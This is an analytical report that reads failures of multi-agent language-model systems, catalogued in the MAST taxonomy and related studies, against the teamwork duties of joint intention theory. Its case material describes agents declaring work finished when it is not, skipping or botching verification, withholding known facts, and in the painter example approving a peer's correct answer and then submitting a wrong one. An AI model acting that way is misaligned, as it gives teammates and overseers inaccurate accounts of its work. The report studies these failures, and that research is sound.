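# Failures of multi-agent language-model systems read as violations of teamwork obligations

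## How failures of multi-agent language-model systems were catalogued

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of software agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Each has its own prompt (the instructions that give it a role), its own message history and often its own tools, such as a program that runs code. Developers hope the agents will divide the work and catch one another's mistakes, but the gains over a single agent have often been small. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that ChatDev, a well-known system for writing software, could get as few as 25% of its tasks right.

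In 2024 and 2025 researchers began to read the logs of failed runs and classify what had gone wrong. Many of the failures they found also occur in badly run human teams. For example, one agent keeps a useful fact to itself, another ignores a colleague's correct answer, or an agent declares the job finished when it isn't. Around 1990, the artificial intelligence researchers Levesque, Cohen and Nunes had developed joint intention theory, which sets out what agents must do for each other once they share a commitment to a goal. Whether the failures of language-model teams break those obligations depends on what the agents knew and did, so this report examines the failure records first.

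### Four team designs

ChatDev imitates a software company. Its agents play a chief executive (CEO), a chief technology officer (CTO), a chief product officer (CPO), a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. Work passes through design, coding and testing phases, each divided into subtasks. Two agents discuss each subtask. One opens the conversation and states the goal, and the other assists. The conversation ends when either agent writes a fixed marker. ChatDev's prompts also encourage the assisting agent to ask for further details over several turns before it answers.

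HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing code. A Planner plans the work and directs three kinds of subordinate: a Navigator that explores the code, an Editor that changes files and an Executor that runs tests. Each message from the Planner has a field for background and a field for the instruction. The messages go into queues, and the subordinates take work from them in parallel. A subordinate therefore gets most of its information about the purpose of a task from the background field.

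AppWorld is a set of test tasks that use imitation apps, including a shop, a music player and e-mail. Cemri and colleagues built their own team of agents for it. Each app has its own agent, which has the documentation for that app. A Supervisor receives the task, holds the user's passwords and contact details, and talks with the app agents one at a time. The app agents have instructions to ask the Supervisor whenever something is unclear. This design splits the necessary knowledge between agents, so a run can fail simply because one of them did not ask for or share information.

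MathChat is the smallest of the four and runs on AG2 (formerly AutoGen), a toolkit for building conversations between agents. A Student agent and an Assistant agent work together on a math problem, and the Assistant can run Python code.

### Making the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by studying systems like these. They started with about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. A trace is a log of the messages, stated reasoning, tool calls and outputs from one run. The traces came from the four systems above and from MetaGPT, another simulated software company, whose agents work like an assembly line and follow written operating procedures.

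Six annotators read the traces using grounded theory, a social-science method that draws categories from the material instead of testing categories chosen in advance. An annotator labels a stretch of a trace, writes a note on it and compares the label with earlier ones, continuing until new traces reveal no new kinds of failure. The group then merged related labels into failure modes. It left out faults that a single model can produce on its own, such as repeated text. Because the categories were not taken from a theory of teamwork, MAST is a fairer test of joint intention theory than a list drawn up to illustrate that theory would be.

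Three annotators then checked whether they could apply the labels consistently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. In the first version of the paper, the opening round covered five traces and produced a kappa of 0.24, which is poor. The annotators argued over the definitions, and split, merged, added and deleted modes until they agreed on all five traces. They then reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. These figures are high, but the annotators had just negotiated the definitions with one another, and people working only from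 the written definitions might agree less.

Labelling by hand was too slow to cover many more traces, so the group gave the definitions, with examples, to OpenAI's o1 model and had it do the labelling. Against the human labels on a handful of traces, o1 reached an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77. The accuracy overstates how well it did, because most modes are absent from most traces and an annotator that nearly always answered "absent" would also score highly. Putting both figures into the formula for kappa gives a chance agreement of about 74%. Its recall and precision are more informative. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of its own marks matched a human one. Without the examples, its kappa was only 0.58.

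The current version of the paper covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including two new ones, Magentic-One and OpenManus. People labelled only 210 of these traces, so most of MAST's statistics rest on the automated annotator. The agents mostly ran on models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers now use much stronger models, so the counts are best read as a record of how agent teams failed in 2024 and 2025.

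### The fourteen failure modes

MAST sorts its modes into three categories. The numbers are the authors' own.

| Category | Mode | Name | What happens in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | FM-1.1 | Disobey task specification | The work breaks a requirement or constraint that the task stated |
| | FM-1.2 | Disobey role specification | An agent departs from the responsibilities of its role and may behave like another agent |
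| | FM-1.3 | Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps they have already completed |
| | FM-1.4 | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of account and an agent returns to an earlier state of the conversation |
| | FM-1.5 | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise what should end the interaction and may carry on needlessly |
| Inter-agent misalignment | FM-2.1 | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose its context and progress |
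| | FM-2.2 | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete information and does not ask for more |
| | FM-2.3 | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective of the task |
| | FM-2.4 | Information withholding | An agent has information that could affect other agents' decisions and does not share it |
| | FM-2.5 | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards, or hardly considers, what another agent told it or recommended |
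| | FM-2.6 | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not fit the reasoning it has just given |
| Task verification | FM-3.1 | Premature termination | The interaction ends before agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives |
| | FM-3.2 | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all of the checking that the result needs |
| | FM-3.3 | Incorrect verification | Agents check the result, but the check does not properly validate what matters |

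A theory of obligations would group these failures differently. Stopping too late falls under system design and stopping too early under verification, though both depend on whether the agents know the state of their common task. Most definitions also do not refer to what an agent believed. FM-2.4 (information withholding) comes closest, since an agent can only withhold information it has. An annotator can assign FM-1.1 (disobeying the task specification) just by comparing the product with the request, so the same label covers an agent that forgot the requirement, one that never received it, and one that had it in view and did something else. To judge whether the agent violated a duty, an annotator has to go back to the trace and determine which of these happened.

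### Poor organisation or poor understanding of others

Cemri and colleagues attributed much of the failure to organisational design. They conjectured that better base models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. They pointed to research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. These organisations keep a strict hierarchy, and an agent that oversteps its role (FM-1.2) undermines it. They also defer to expertise, which an agent fails to do when it does not ask for clarification (FM-2.2). These parallels are suggestive, but they do not show that the failures have the same cause in both settings.

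Their other diagnosis is that the agents themselves fail to model what information other agents need. In one AppWorld run, the Supervisor told the agent for the phone app to log in with an e-mail address as the username. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the e-mail address anyway. The login failed, and the agent never passed on what it had read. The Supervisor never asked about the login details, and after a few more exchanges it marked the task as failed.

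There is decent evidence that organisation matters. When both systems used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had far fewer system-design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, while ChatDev, which has dedicated review and testing phases, had fewer verification failures. Redesign also helped, but only to a limited extent. ChatDev completed 8 of 32 programming tasks correctly (25.0%) in its original form, 11 (34.4%) with clearer role prompts, and 13 (40.6%) with a loop that sent work back until the CTO agent judged the reviews satisfactory. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, and more than half the programs were still wrong. In MathChat with GPT-4, a better prompt raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while a new division of roles brought no significant gain.

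The conjecture about base models looks weaker. When Cemri and colleagues put two open-source models into the same two frameworks, with the organisation unchanged, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B produced far fewer failures than the smaller and older CodeLlama-7B. Later work on debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise after reading each other's answers, also suggests that organisation matters less. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed one feature at a time on the same questions. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, hierarchy did not lower the overall failure rate, and going from three agents to seven did not lower it significantly. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. A debate has little division of labour for roles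 to organise, so these results do not refute the MAST paper's claims about software companies, but they are evidence against treating structure as the general explanation.

The two diagnoses have different implications for whether the agents violated teamwork obligations. If the organisation was at fault, the agents may have done all that their position allowed, and the designer is to blame. But the phone agent can be faulted for its silence, because it had the relevant fact and a colleague to tell.

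### From a label to a cause

A MAST label records that something happened in a run, not that it caused the run to fail. Cemri and colleagues had their annotator label ChatDev and MetaGPT traces without knowing the outcome, and it marked failures in successful runs too. Skipped and faulty checks appeared in both groups, but information withholding and unawareness of termination conditions appeared only in failed runs, which makes them better candidates for causes. Pitre and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale, finding at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. The failed debates differed mostly in that the agents did not correct their mistakes. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents agreed on an answer too early in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones.

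Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems, is the catalogue that comes closest to identifying causes. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to name, for each log, one agent and the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is close to asking whether keeping an obligation would have saved the task. But annotators can name only one culprit. In the AppWorld run, they would have to choose between the agent that did not tell and the agent that did not ask, although both may well be at fault under a theory of teamwork. The annotators also found the judgement hard and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels. The best automated method picked the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a follow-up, still describes the problem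 as difficult because runs are long and the agents' behaviour is tightly coupled.

Some failures involve no teamwork that could be judged. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) re-implemented more than 20 published methods in one codebase and read the error logs of some of them. One method, AgentVerse, begins by having a model recruit a team and list its members in a set format. With a mid-sized model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 57.44% of the failures on a mathematics test and 52.89% on a test of general knowledge. If the list of members is garbled, there may be no team, and so no commitment to break. These shares come from one framework with one fairly weak model, so they don't show how common such failures are elsewhere. In another system, OWL-Roleplaying, running on the stronger GPT-4.1, errors in using tools accounted for 45.0% of failures. A tool error does not in itself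 violate a teamwork obligation, though failing to report it might.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan, Amershi and colleagues, Microsoft, December 2024) catalogues problems in communication between agents and people. It is relevant to what an agent should tell its user, who is arguably a member of the team, but it cannot show how agents treat each other when no person is in the conversation.

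Later critics have mostly objected that MAST is too coarse for their purposes. Pitre and colleagues argue that earlier taxonomies under-specify communication, since a correct minority answer can be lost between agents even when no single agent makes an obvious error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a developer who knows only a system's architecture cannot use MAST to predict which of the fourteen failure modes to expect. An account of what agents owed one another might help with such predictions, provided it specifies when they were under an obligation.

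## Joint intention theory and the duties it places on teammates

Joint intention theory extends Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's earlier definition of intention from single agents to groups. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with ordinary road traffic. Drivers act simultaneously, and signs and rules coordinate them, but they are not a team. Drivers in a convoy are a team, and much of the theory comes from explaining the difference.

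### The convoy

Suppose driver A is leading driver B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this. Tuomela and Miller described joint intention in roughly these terms, as did Grosz and Sidner, whose work later developed into the SharedPlans theory.

A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives. A rational agent gives up a goal that he believes is impossible, so A stops trying to lead B, and nothing in the arrangement prevents him from speeding away and leaving B confused. Similarly, once B recognises where he is, he has achieved his goal and can pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering what A will think.

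The convoy can also fall apart when neither driver has discovered anything, if each merely thinks the other might have. For example, A makes a turn, and B wrongly concludes that A can no longer lead him and makes other plans for getting home. Or B pulls over with car trouble, and A assumes that B now knows the way and drives on. Even if A would stop and wait, B may not know that and may hesitate to pull over when he needs to. The same doubt can arise about what A thinks B thinks, and so on without end.

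Real convoys cope with all this. A signals when it is time to set off, the drivers keep each other in sight, and B signals when he knows his way. Until B signals, A assumes that he is still following. A also avoids actions that would make it impossible for B to follow, such as racing through a light as it turns red. People don't usually agree on these points beforehand. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of acting together that would imply this behaviour.

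### One agent's commitment

The definitions use a small formal language, in which x and y stand for agents and p and q for statements that may be true or false.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BEL(x, p) | x believes p |
| GOAL(x, p) | x has p as a goal |
| MB(x, y, p) | x and y mutually believe p: each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later time |
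| □¬p | p is not true now and never will be |
| UNTIL(c; r) | r stays true at least until c comes true |

An agent's individual commitment to a goal is a persistent goal:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q); GOAL(x, ◇p))

In words, x believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. The goal lasts at least until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, x's reason for having the goal, is false. For example, A may be leading B home only because B wants to go there. If A comes to believe that B no longer wants to, A may drop the goal even though he could still achieve it.

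An intention is a persistent goal to have done an action while believing throughout that one was doing it. The belief requirement rules out accidental success, so someone who drives around at random and happens to arrive home has not carried out an intention to drive home.

### From one agent to two

The obvious way to define a joint goal is to treat the two agents as one and put mutual belief wherever the individual definition has belief. Let MG(x, y, p), a mutual goal, mean that x and y mutually believe that both of them want p to become true. Then the first attempt at a joint persistent goal is:

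JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q); MG(x, y, p))

The computer scientist Henry Kautz noticed a flaw in this definition. Suppose that A alone comes to believe that he cannot lead B home. A must drop the goal, so he and B no longer have a mutual goal. But the definition requires their mutual goal to last until they mutually believe it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and B does not yet believe any of these. By the definition, then, A and B never had a joint goal. The definition works only for teams whose members can never privately discover that they have succeeded or that they cannot succeed.

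If the goal instead lapsed as soon as the mutual belief behind it did, the problem with the original convoy would return, because any doubt about the other driver would end the agreement. The underlying difficulty is that a single agent who finds a goal impossible knows enough to drop it, but a team may not when only one member has found this out.

Levesque and colleagues solved this by weakening what each member can assume about the other. They defined a weak goal:

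WG(x, y, p) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)] ∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))] ∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]

An agent with a weak goal may simply still want p. Otherwise the agent has found out that p is true, or that it never will be, and wants both teammates to believe so mutually. Let WMG(x, y, p) mean that x and y mutually believe that each has this weak goal with respect to the other. The final definition of a joint persistent goal is then:

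JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q); WMG(x, y, p))

Only the last term has changed. Both drivers initially want p. After that, each can assume only that the other is either still working on p or has learned the status of p and is trying to make it known. If A makes an odd turn, B no longer has reason to infer that A has quietly given up, because if A had given up, A would be trying to tell him.

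In the joint definition, q works as an escape clause. Once the agents mutually believe that q is false, the commitment ends, even if they could still achieve p. For example, q could become false when an expiry date passes, when the agents can't resolve a disagreement, or when they reach a cap on messages that both know about.

### What the definition implies

Theorem 2 links the joint commitment to individual ones:

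JPG(x, y, p) → PGOAL(x, p) ∧ PGOAL(y, p)

To see why, take any later moment at which x believes neither that p is true nor that it is impossible. The two agents cannot then mutually believe either of these things, because a mutual belief has to include x's own. The joint commitment therefore still requires x to have a weak goal. Two of the three ways of having one depend on x believing that p is true or impossible, which x does not. So x must still want p. The same argument holds for y, and at every such moment, which makes p a persistent goal for both. (The theorem leaves out the escape clause.)

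The philosopher John Searle had asked where individual intentions come from if joint intentions are not just sums of them, given that only individuals act. In joint intention theory, individual intentions follow from the joint commitment. That commitment also means B cannot drop the goal merely because he suspects that A has dropped it, or that A suspects him of having dropped it.

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that privately discovers that the goal is impossible:

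JPG(x, y, p) ∧ C → UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p); [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ ¬MB(x, y, □¬p)] → PGOAL(x, MB(x, y, □¬p)))

Condition C guarantees that x will not change its mind about p being impossible. When x discovers the impossibility, it drops p as a goal, and the joint persistent goal no longer holds. But the two agents do not yet mutually believe that p is impossible, so the UNTIL clause of their original commitment still applies and x must still have a weak goal. Since x believes that p is impossible, this weak goal can only be to make that belief mutual. x keeps this goal until it is achieved, so it is a persistent goal. Theorem 4 gives the same result, by the same argument, for an agent that privately discovers that p has come true.

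In the convoy, then, B can't just go home when he recognises the road. The joint action was for A to lead and B to follow until B knew the way. That action is now complete, but only B has realised this, so he has a persistent goal of letting A know.

Levesque and colleagues draw a comparison with contracts. A contractor has to complete the work and also show the client that it is complete. This is why contracts usually name concrete deliverables, and why a contract that required someone merely to think about something would be strange.

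Levesque and colleagues give two reasons for B to keep following even when A might be about to tell him that the trip is hopeless. First, B knows that A is committed to telling him if it is, so any wasted effort will end. Second, if both drivers stopped at the first doubt, the convoy would fail even when nothing was wrong. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each make the safe choice for themselves end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

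### Joint intention

A joint persistent goal is a commitment to a result. A joint intention is a commitment to do an action together, knowingly. Let KNOWN(x, y, a) mean that x and y go on mutually believing that they are doing action a until they have done it:

KNOWN(x, y, a) = UNTIL(DONE(x, y, a); MB(x, y, DOING(x, y, a)))

The definition of a joint intention is then:

JI(x, y, a, q) = JPG(x, y, DONE(x, y, KNOWN(x, y, a)?; a), q)

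The question mark denotes a test that must hold when action a begins. The whole formula means that x and y have a joint persistent goal to have done a and to have mutually believed, until they finished, that they were doing it.

Levesque and colleagues only sketched the consequences of this definition, but several bear on teams of software agents. Each agent usually has its own part in the action. Since both want the whole action done, neither will deliberately make the other's part impossible. If one has finished but sees the other struggling, it will want to redo its own part so that the whole succeeds. On a software team, for example, a programmer agent would want to revise working code if the tester couldn't run it.

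However, neither agent is committed to its own part in isolation. Lifting one end of a piano alone is pointless, and an agent that finds its partner's part impossible may refuse to do its own. So an agent that stops work has not necessarily let its partner down. That depends on what it believed about the joint action when it stopped, and whether it made that belief known.

### The three duties

These results give each member of a team three duties.

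**The duty to persist** comes from Theorem 2. An agent must keep pursuing the joint goal until it believes the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. Boredom, a partner's silence and a suspicion that the partner has given up are not sufficient reasons to stop.

**The duty to report status** comes from Theorems 3 and 4. An agent that privately learns that the goal is achieved or impossible must make that mutually believed. Sending a message may not be enough. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes a protocol for setting up joint commitments in which an agent must resend a message it believes didn't get through.

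The duty to report status covers only whether the team has reached the goal and whether it still can. It does not require an agent to share a fact that would merely help the team reach the goal. An agent pursuing the goal may still have good reason to share such a fact, but that reason comes from the duty to persist, together with the agent's understanding of what its partner needs.

**The duty to keep the action mutually known** comes from the definition of joint intention. Agents have to believe throughout that they are doing the action together, so they need to signal the start, hand over turns clearly and reassure each other along the way. This explains many of the small words in conversation, such as "ready", "OK" and "uh-huh". *Confirmations and Joint Action* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) derives the confirmations people gave each other in an experiment from the assumption that they jointly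 intended to do the task. *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity* (Levesque) does the same for elaborations and requests for clarification. An agent that fails to ask about an unclear instruction may therefore be breaking this duty.

Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, could not see how the theory went beyond what people already believe about joint action, and found it too far from a working machine. The first criticism has some merit, since people know without a theorem that teammates should tell each other when the job is over. But the theory's definitions are more precise than common sense about when that obligation begins and ends. They make it depend on a particular belief, and they separate a failure to report that the goal is impossible from a failure to share a useful hint. A label such as "information withholding"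 leaves out these distinctions.

### Assumptions, and the problem of irrelevance

To simplify their theory, Levesque and colleagues assumed that an agent that comes to think the goal unachievable never changes its mind, and that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief about the goal. They set aside cases in which an agent cannot make the goal's status known, for instance because communication is impossible. Both assumptions may fail for language-model agents. A programmer agent may declare a bug unfixable and fix it two messages later, and messages between agents may arrive late or not at all. This communication problem comes up again in the case of agents that failed to stop. The definitions also cover only two agents, although Tambe and others have applied them to larger teams.

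A joint commitment ends when teammates mutually believe that q is false and the goal is therefore irrelevant, but the 1990 definition of a weak goal does not cover an agent that comes to believe this privately. Wilsker (1996), in *A Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration Theories*, noticed this gap and concluded that such an agent could abandon the commitment without telling anyone.

Read strictly, the 1990 definition has a different result. The UNTIL clause still requires the agent to have a weak goal, and since the agent doesn't believe p is true or impossible, it must go on wanting p. If A learned that B no longer wanted to go home, A would have to keep leading B there, with no goal of mentioning what he had learned. If A sensibly dropped the goal instead, Kautz's problem would return, and the two would never have had a joint goal. On either reading, Wilsker is right that the definition needs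 another clause.

*Confirmations and Joint Action* added a fourth case to the weak goal, in which the agent believes that q, the reason for the goal, is false and wants both agents to mutually believe this. Hoffman reads *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) as also requiring teammates to communicate when an activity ends because it has succeeded, become unachievable or become irrelevant. Hoffman's own summary of the weak goal mentions only achievement and impossibility, but Tambe's restatement, which draws on *Teamwork*, includes irrelevance, and Peter Stone's lecture slides list the same four cases. The later, four-case version is the better guide for designing agents, since a teammate working on a pointless goal needs to be told just as much as one working on an impossible goal.

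Wilsker also found that the version in *Confirmations and Joint Action* differs in requiring the agents to know mutually, in advance, that their weak goals will last. Without this requirement, he argues, B might doubt A's commitment whenever A did something unexplained, instead of relying on A to say if anything had changed.

### What a violation would be

Strictly speaking, nobody can violate a joint commitment as Levesque and colleagues define it, because the UNTIL clause is a condition on the future. If A drives off without any goal of telling B, his weak goal has ended too soon, so the clause was false from the start and A and B were never jointly committed, whatever B believed. The definition allows for an agent who tries and fails, such as a driver who wants to signal but has a broken horn, but not for one who was committed and then stopped caring.

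Levesque and colleagues accept something close to this reading. They write that there is no joint commitment if one party is suspicious of the other's goals, even if the other thinks there is one. They also say that their account can't help anyone tell true commitment from deception, and only makes precise what one would be looking for. This reading is useless for judging failures, because any agent that kept a discovery to itself and never meant to share it would not count as a teammate, and so would have had no duty to share it.

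One can also treat the definition as a specification for designing agents. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, say that such principles provide specifications for artificial agents as well as approximating a theory of human action. Tambe, who used the theory to help build teams of simulated helicopter pilots, likewise says that theories of teamwork are meant as specifications, not as formulas to run directly through a theorem prover. On this reading, A fails to meet the specification when he drives off without a word, because it requires him to tell B.

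The weakness of the design-rule reading is that perhaps no one adopted the rule. A team of agents can fail to meet the requirements of joint intention theory even if its developers never heard of the theory, and in that case the failure breaks no commitment that the developers or the agents made. One can say only that a team built to follow the rule would have acted differently.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who act together have obligations to each other. *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* (Roth, 2004) retells her best-known example. Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack speeds up so much that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to complain that they were walking together. Roth, who prefers to speak of commitments rather than obligations, adds that Jack could tell a passer-by who criticised him to mind his own business, but he couldn't say that to Sue.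 She complains as a participant in the walk, and a prediction about Jack's behaviour wouldn't explain her special standing to do so.

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, makes obligation one of three tests that any account of shared intention must pass. In her own account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend "as a body" to do something. The obligations come with that commitment and do not have to be moral.

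The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees that people who act together often have obligations to each other. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), he argues that these are usually ordinary moral obligations, which arise because people make promises, give assurances and let others rely on them, and that shared activity can exist without them. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, might sing a duet after each has told the other that neither is obligated to go on. If one stops halfway, the other may be surprised, but Bratman thinks the one who stopped has violated no obligation to the other. He also gives cases in which one person coerces the other into joining in, or the shared project is an atrocity.

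Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, adds the example of a string quartet. The cellist keeps time with the violist because she intends that they play the piece together, with plans that fit together and in response to each other. Bratman thinks these intentions and the players' skill explain the performance without appeal to obligation. On his view, someone who shares an intention to travel to Boston and then doesn't get on the plane can still be criticized as irrational, other things equal, because what he does conflicts with what he intends. Deciding whether he has also wronged his companion requires moral premises.

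The cases of coercion and atrocity are weaker evidence against Gilbert than they may appear, because the obligations she describes are not essentially moral, and a criminal may feel wronged by an accomplice who quits. Bratman replies that such a complaint is bluff until someone can state and defend the principle behind it. The singers are a harder case for Gilbert, since they have openly disclaimed any obligation and still seem to be singing together.

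Bratman also differs from joint intention theory over when a person may stop. In his model, each person's intention lasts, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. B could therefore give up the convoy on learning that A had given it up. Under joint intention theory that isn't enough, because B has to know the status of the goal itself. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, not necessary. But they lead to quite different judgments of an agent that quits after its partner has quit.

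The case studies in the following sections use the design-rule reading, which doesn't require deciding whether one program can owe another something or be entitled to complain about it. In those sections, a "violation" means only that an agent didn't do what the rule specifies, and it implies no blame.

### Beliefs and goals in a language-model agent

Even the design-rule reading needs agents with beliefs and goals, because every duty depends on what an agent believes. The formal theory assumes idealized agents, unlike any language model or person. They have perfect insight into their own beliefs and goals, their beliefs are consistent, and their goals are consistent with one another and with their beliefs. They also believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, because the logic treats a belief as something true in every world the agent considers possible.

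Bratman takes a less demanding approach and understands intentions by the role they play. Intentions settle what a person will do, raise questions about how to do it and rule out conflicting options, and people are open to criticism when their intentions clash. Parts of this carry over to a language-model agent. A plan that it writes early in a run stays in its message history and can shape what it writes later, including which options it rejects. An annotator can check whether this happens, though it doesn't show that the model has intentions as people do.

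A workable criterion for attributing beliefs and goals has to rest on what the trace contains. An agent counts as believing something if it writes it in a message or in its stated reasoning, or acts in a way that would make little sense otherwise, and nothing else it writes or does around that time contradicts it. The fact's presence in its prompt or in a document it opened is not enough, since the agent may not have used it. An agent counts as having a goal if it accepts or restates the goal and takes steps towards it. Two agents count as mutually believing something if both received it in a message and both then write or act accordingly. This is only an approximation, because the definition requires an endless series of beliefs, which no finite log can contain.

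The criterion can go wrong because a model may write "understood" as a stock reply, and its written reasoning may not be what produced its action. Cemri and colleagues found enough mismatches between reasoning and action to list them as a separate failure mode, FM-2.6. When an agent's words and actions conflict, the safest conclusion is that the trace doesn't establish the belief, and so doesn't establish a violation.

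### The four-question test

Each case study asks the same four questions.

1. **Was there a joint goal with this content?** The clearest evidence is a request from one agent and a confirmation from the other, which is how Tambe's agents form a joint commitment. But an explicit agreement isn't always necessary. In one of Gilbert's examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start planning the trip, and they then share an intention without having agreed to anything. Language-model agents are often in a similar position, since a developer's prompt tells them to work together and they begin. The content matters as well. Two agents may share the goal of finishing a program without sharing the goal of meeting a requirement that only one of them has seen.

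2. **Did the agent hold the belief that triggers the duty?** For the duty to report status, the agent must have believed that the goal was achieved or impossible. An agent that wrongly thinks the work is going well has made a mistake, but it has nothing to report.

3. **Does the duty cover the act?** The act is whatever the agent should have done and didn't, such as sending a message or carrying on with the work. Some helpful acts fall outside all three duties.

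4. **Would the act have changed the outcome?** One has to imagine the run with this act added and the other agents as they were. A report helps only if the agent that receives it would have used it. This is usually the hardest question to answer, as the annotators of Who&When found with a similar one.

In the convoy, A and B have a joint goal, A comes to believe that he can't achieve it, and the duty to report status requires him to tell B. If B could have asked someone else for directions, he would probably have got home had A told him, so A's silence is a violation that made a difference. Suppose instead that A takes a wrong turn without noticing, and both end up lost. B is no better off, but the test stops at the second question because A never believed that the goal was impossible, so A has led B badly but hasn't broken the duty to report.

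## Ignored input: a correct answer acknowledged and set aside

MAST uses the label FM-2.5 for an agent that disregards what another agent told it. This is one of the rarer modes, at 1.90% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. In their example, a school arithmetic problem, an agent reads a correct answer, agrees with it, and then submits a wrong one. The three duties of joint intention theory barely cover this failure, even though it looks like an obvious breach of teamwork.

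### The painter problem

The trace comes from Multi-Agent Peer Review, a system in which agents solve a problem and comment on each other's solutions. The problem here is to work out how much longer a painter needs if he has 12 rooms to paint, each room takes 7 hours, and he has finished 5 of them.

Seven rooms remain, so he needs 7 × 7 = 49 hours. The agent gets this far. It then works out that the finished rooms took 5 × 7 = 35 hours, and subtracts those too:

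(12 − 5) × 7 − 5 × 7 = 49 − 35 = 14

The agent has now subtracted the finished rooms twice, once as rooms and once as hours. Its answer of 14 hours would be enough for only two rooms.

A peer starts from the total of 12 × 7 = 84 hours, subtracts 35 and gets 49. The system passes this solution to the agent and asks it to review the reasoning step by step and give feedback, with an optional confidence rating from 1 to 10. The agent rates its confidence at 10. It approves the 84 and the 35, but claims the peer made a calculation error by writing 84 − (7 × 5) = 49 instead of 84 − 35 = 49, which is the same calculation. It still agrees that the painter needs 49 more hours. Later it says it has considered "the correct solutions and feedback provided by the other agents", but gives 14 as its final answer.

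Cemri and colleagues marked this trace with both FM-2.5 and FM-3.3 (incorrect verification). FM-2.6, the mismatch between reasoning and action, arguably also fits, and it is about seven times as common as FM-2.5 in their data. Some cases of ignored input may therefore have been labeled as other failures.

### Did the agents share a goal?

The first of the test's four questions is already hard to answer. One prompt asks the agent to solve the problem, and the next asks it to comment on someone else's solution, but neither asks the agents to settle on one answer. Similarly, a journal referee and an author may both want the review done properly, but the author hasn't agreed to accept the referee's opinion, and the referee hasn't agreed to make the paper correct. If the agents shared only the goal of exchanging reviews, then the agent did its part, though badly, and broke no commitment to a correct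 answer, because there was none. Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* distinguishes drivers in ordinary traffic from drivers in a convoy, who act as a team, and the agents would be closer to the drivers in ordinary traffic.

I think this is the better reading of the prompts, but a developer could easily have asked for an agreed answer, and many systems require one. So suppose the two agents were jointly committed to giving a single correct answer.

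The second question is which answer the agent believed, and the trace doesn't show this. The agent endorsed 49 with full confidence and then submitted 14. If it believed 49, it had already told its peer so in its review, and its fault was submitting a different number. If it believed 14, it thought the goal had been achieved and was obliged to make that a mutual belief with its peer.

Under either reading, the duties do not cover taking the peer's answer seriously, which seems to be the missing act. Joint intention theory specifies what agents must do once they have a belief about the goal, but it has no rule for how they should form that belief or how much a teammate's word should count.

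### What disagreement rules out

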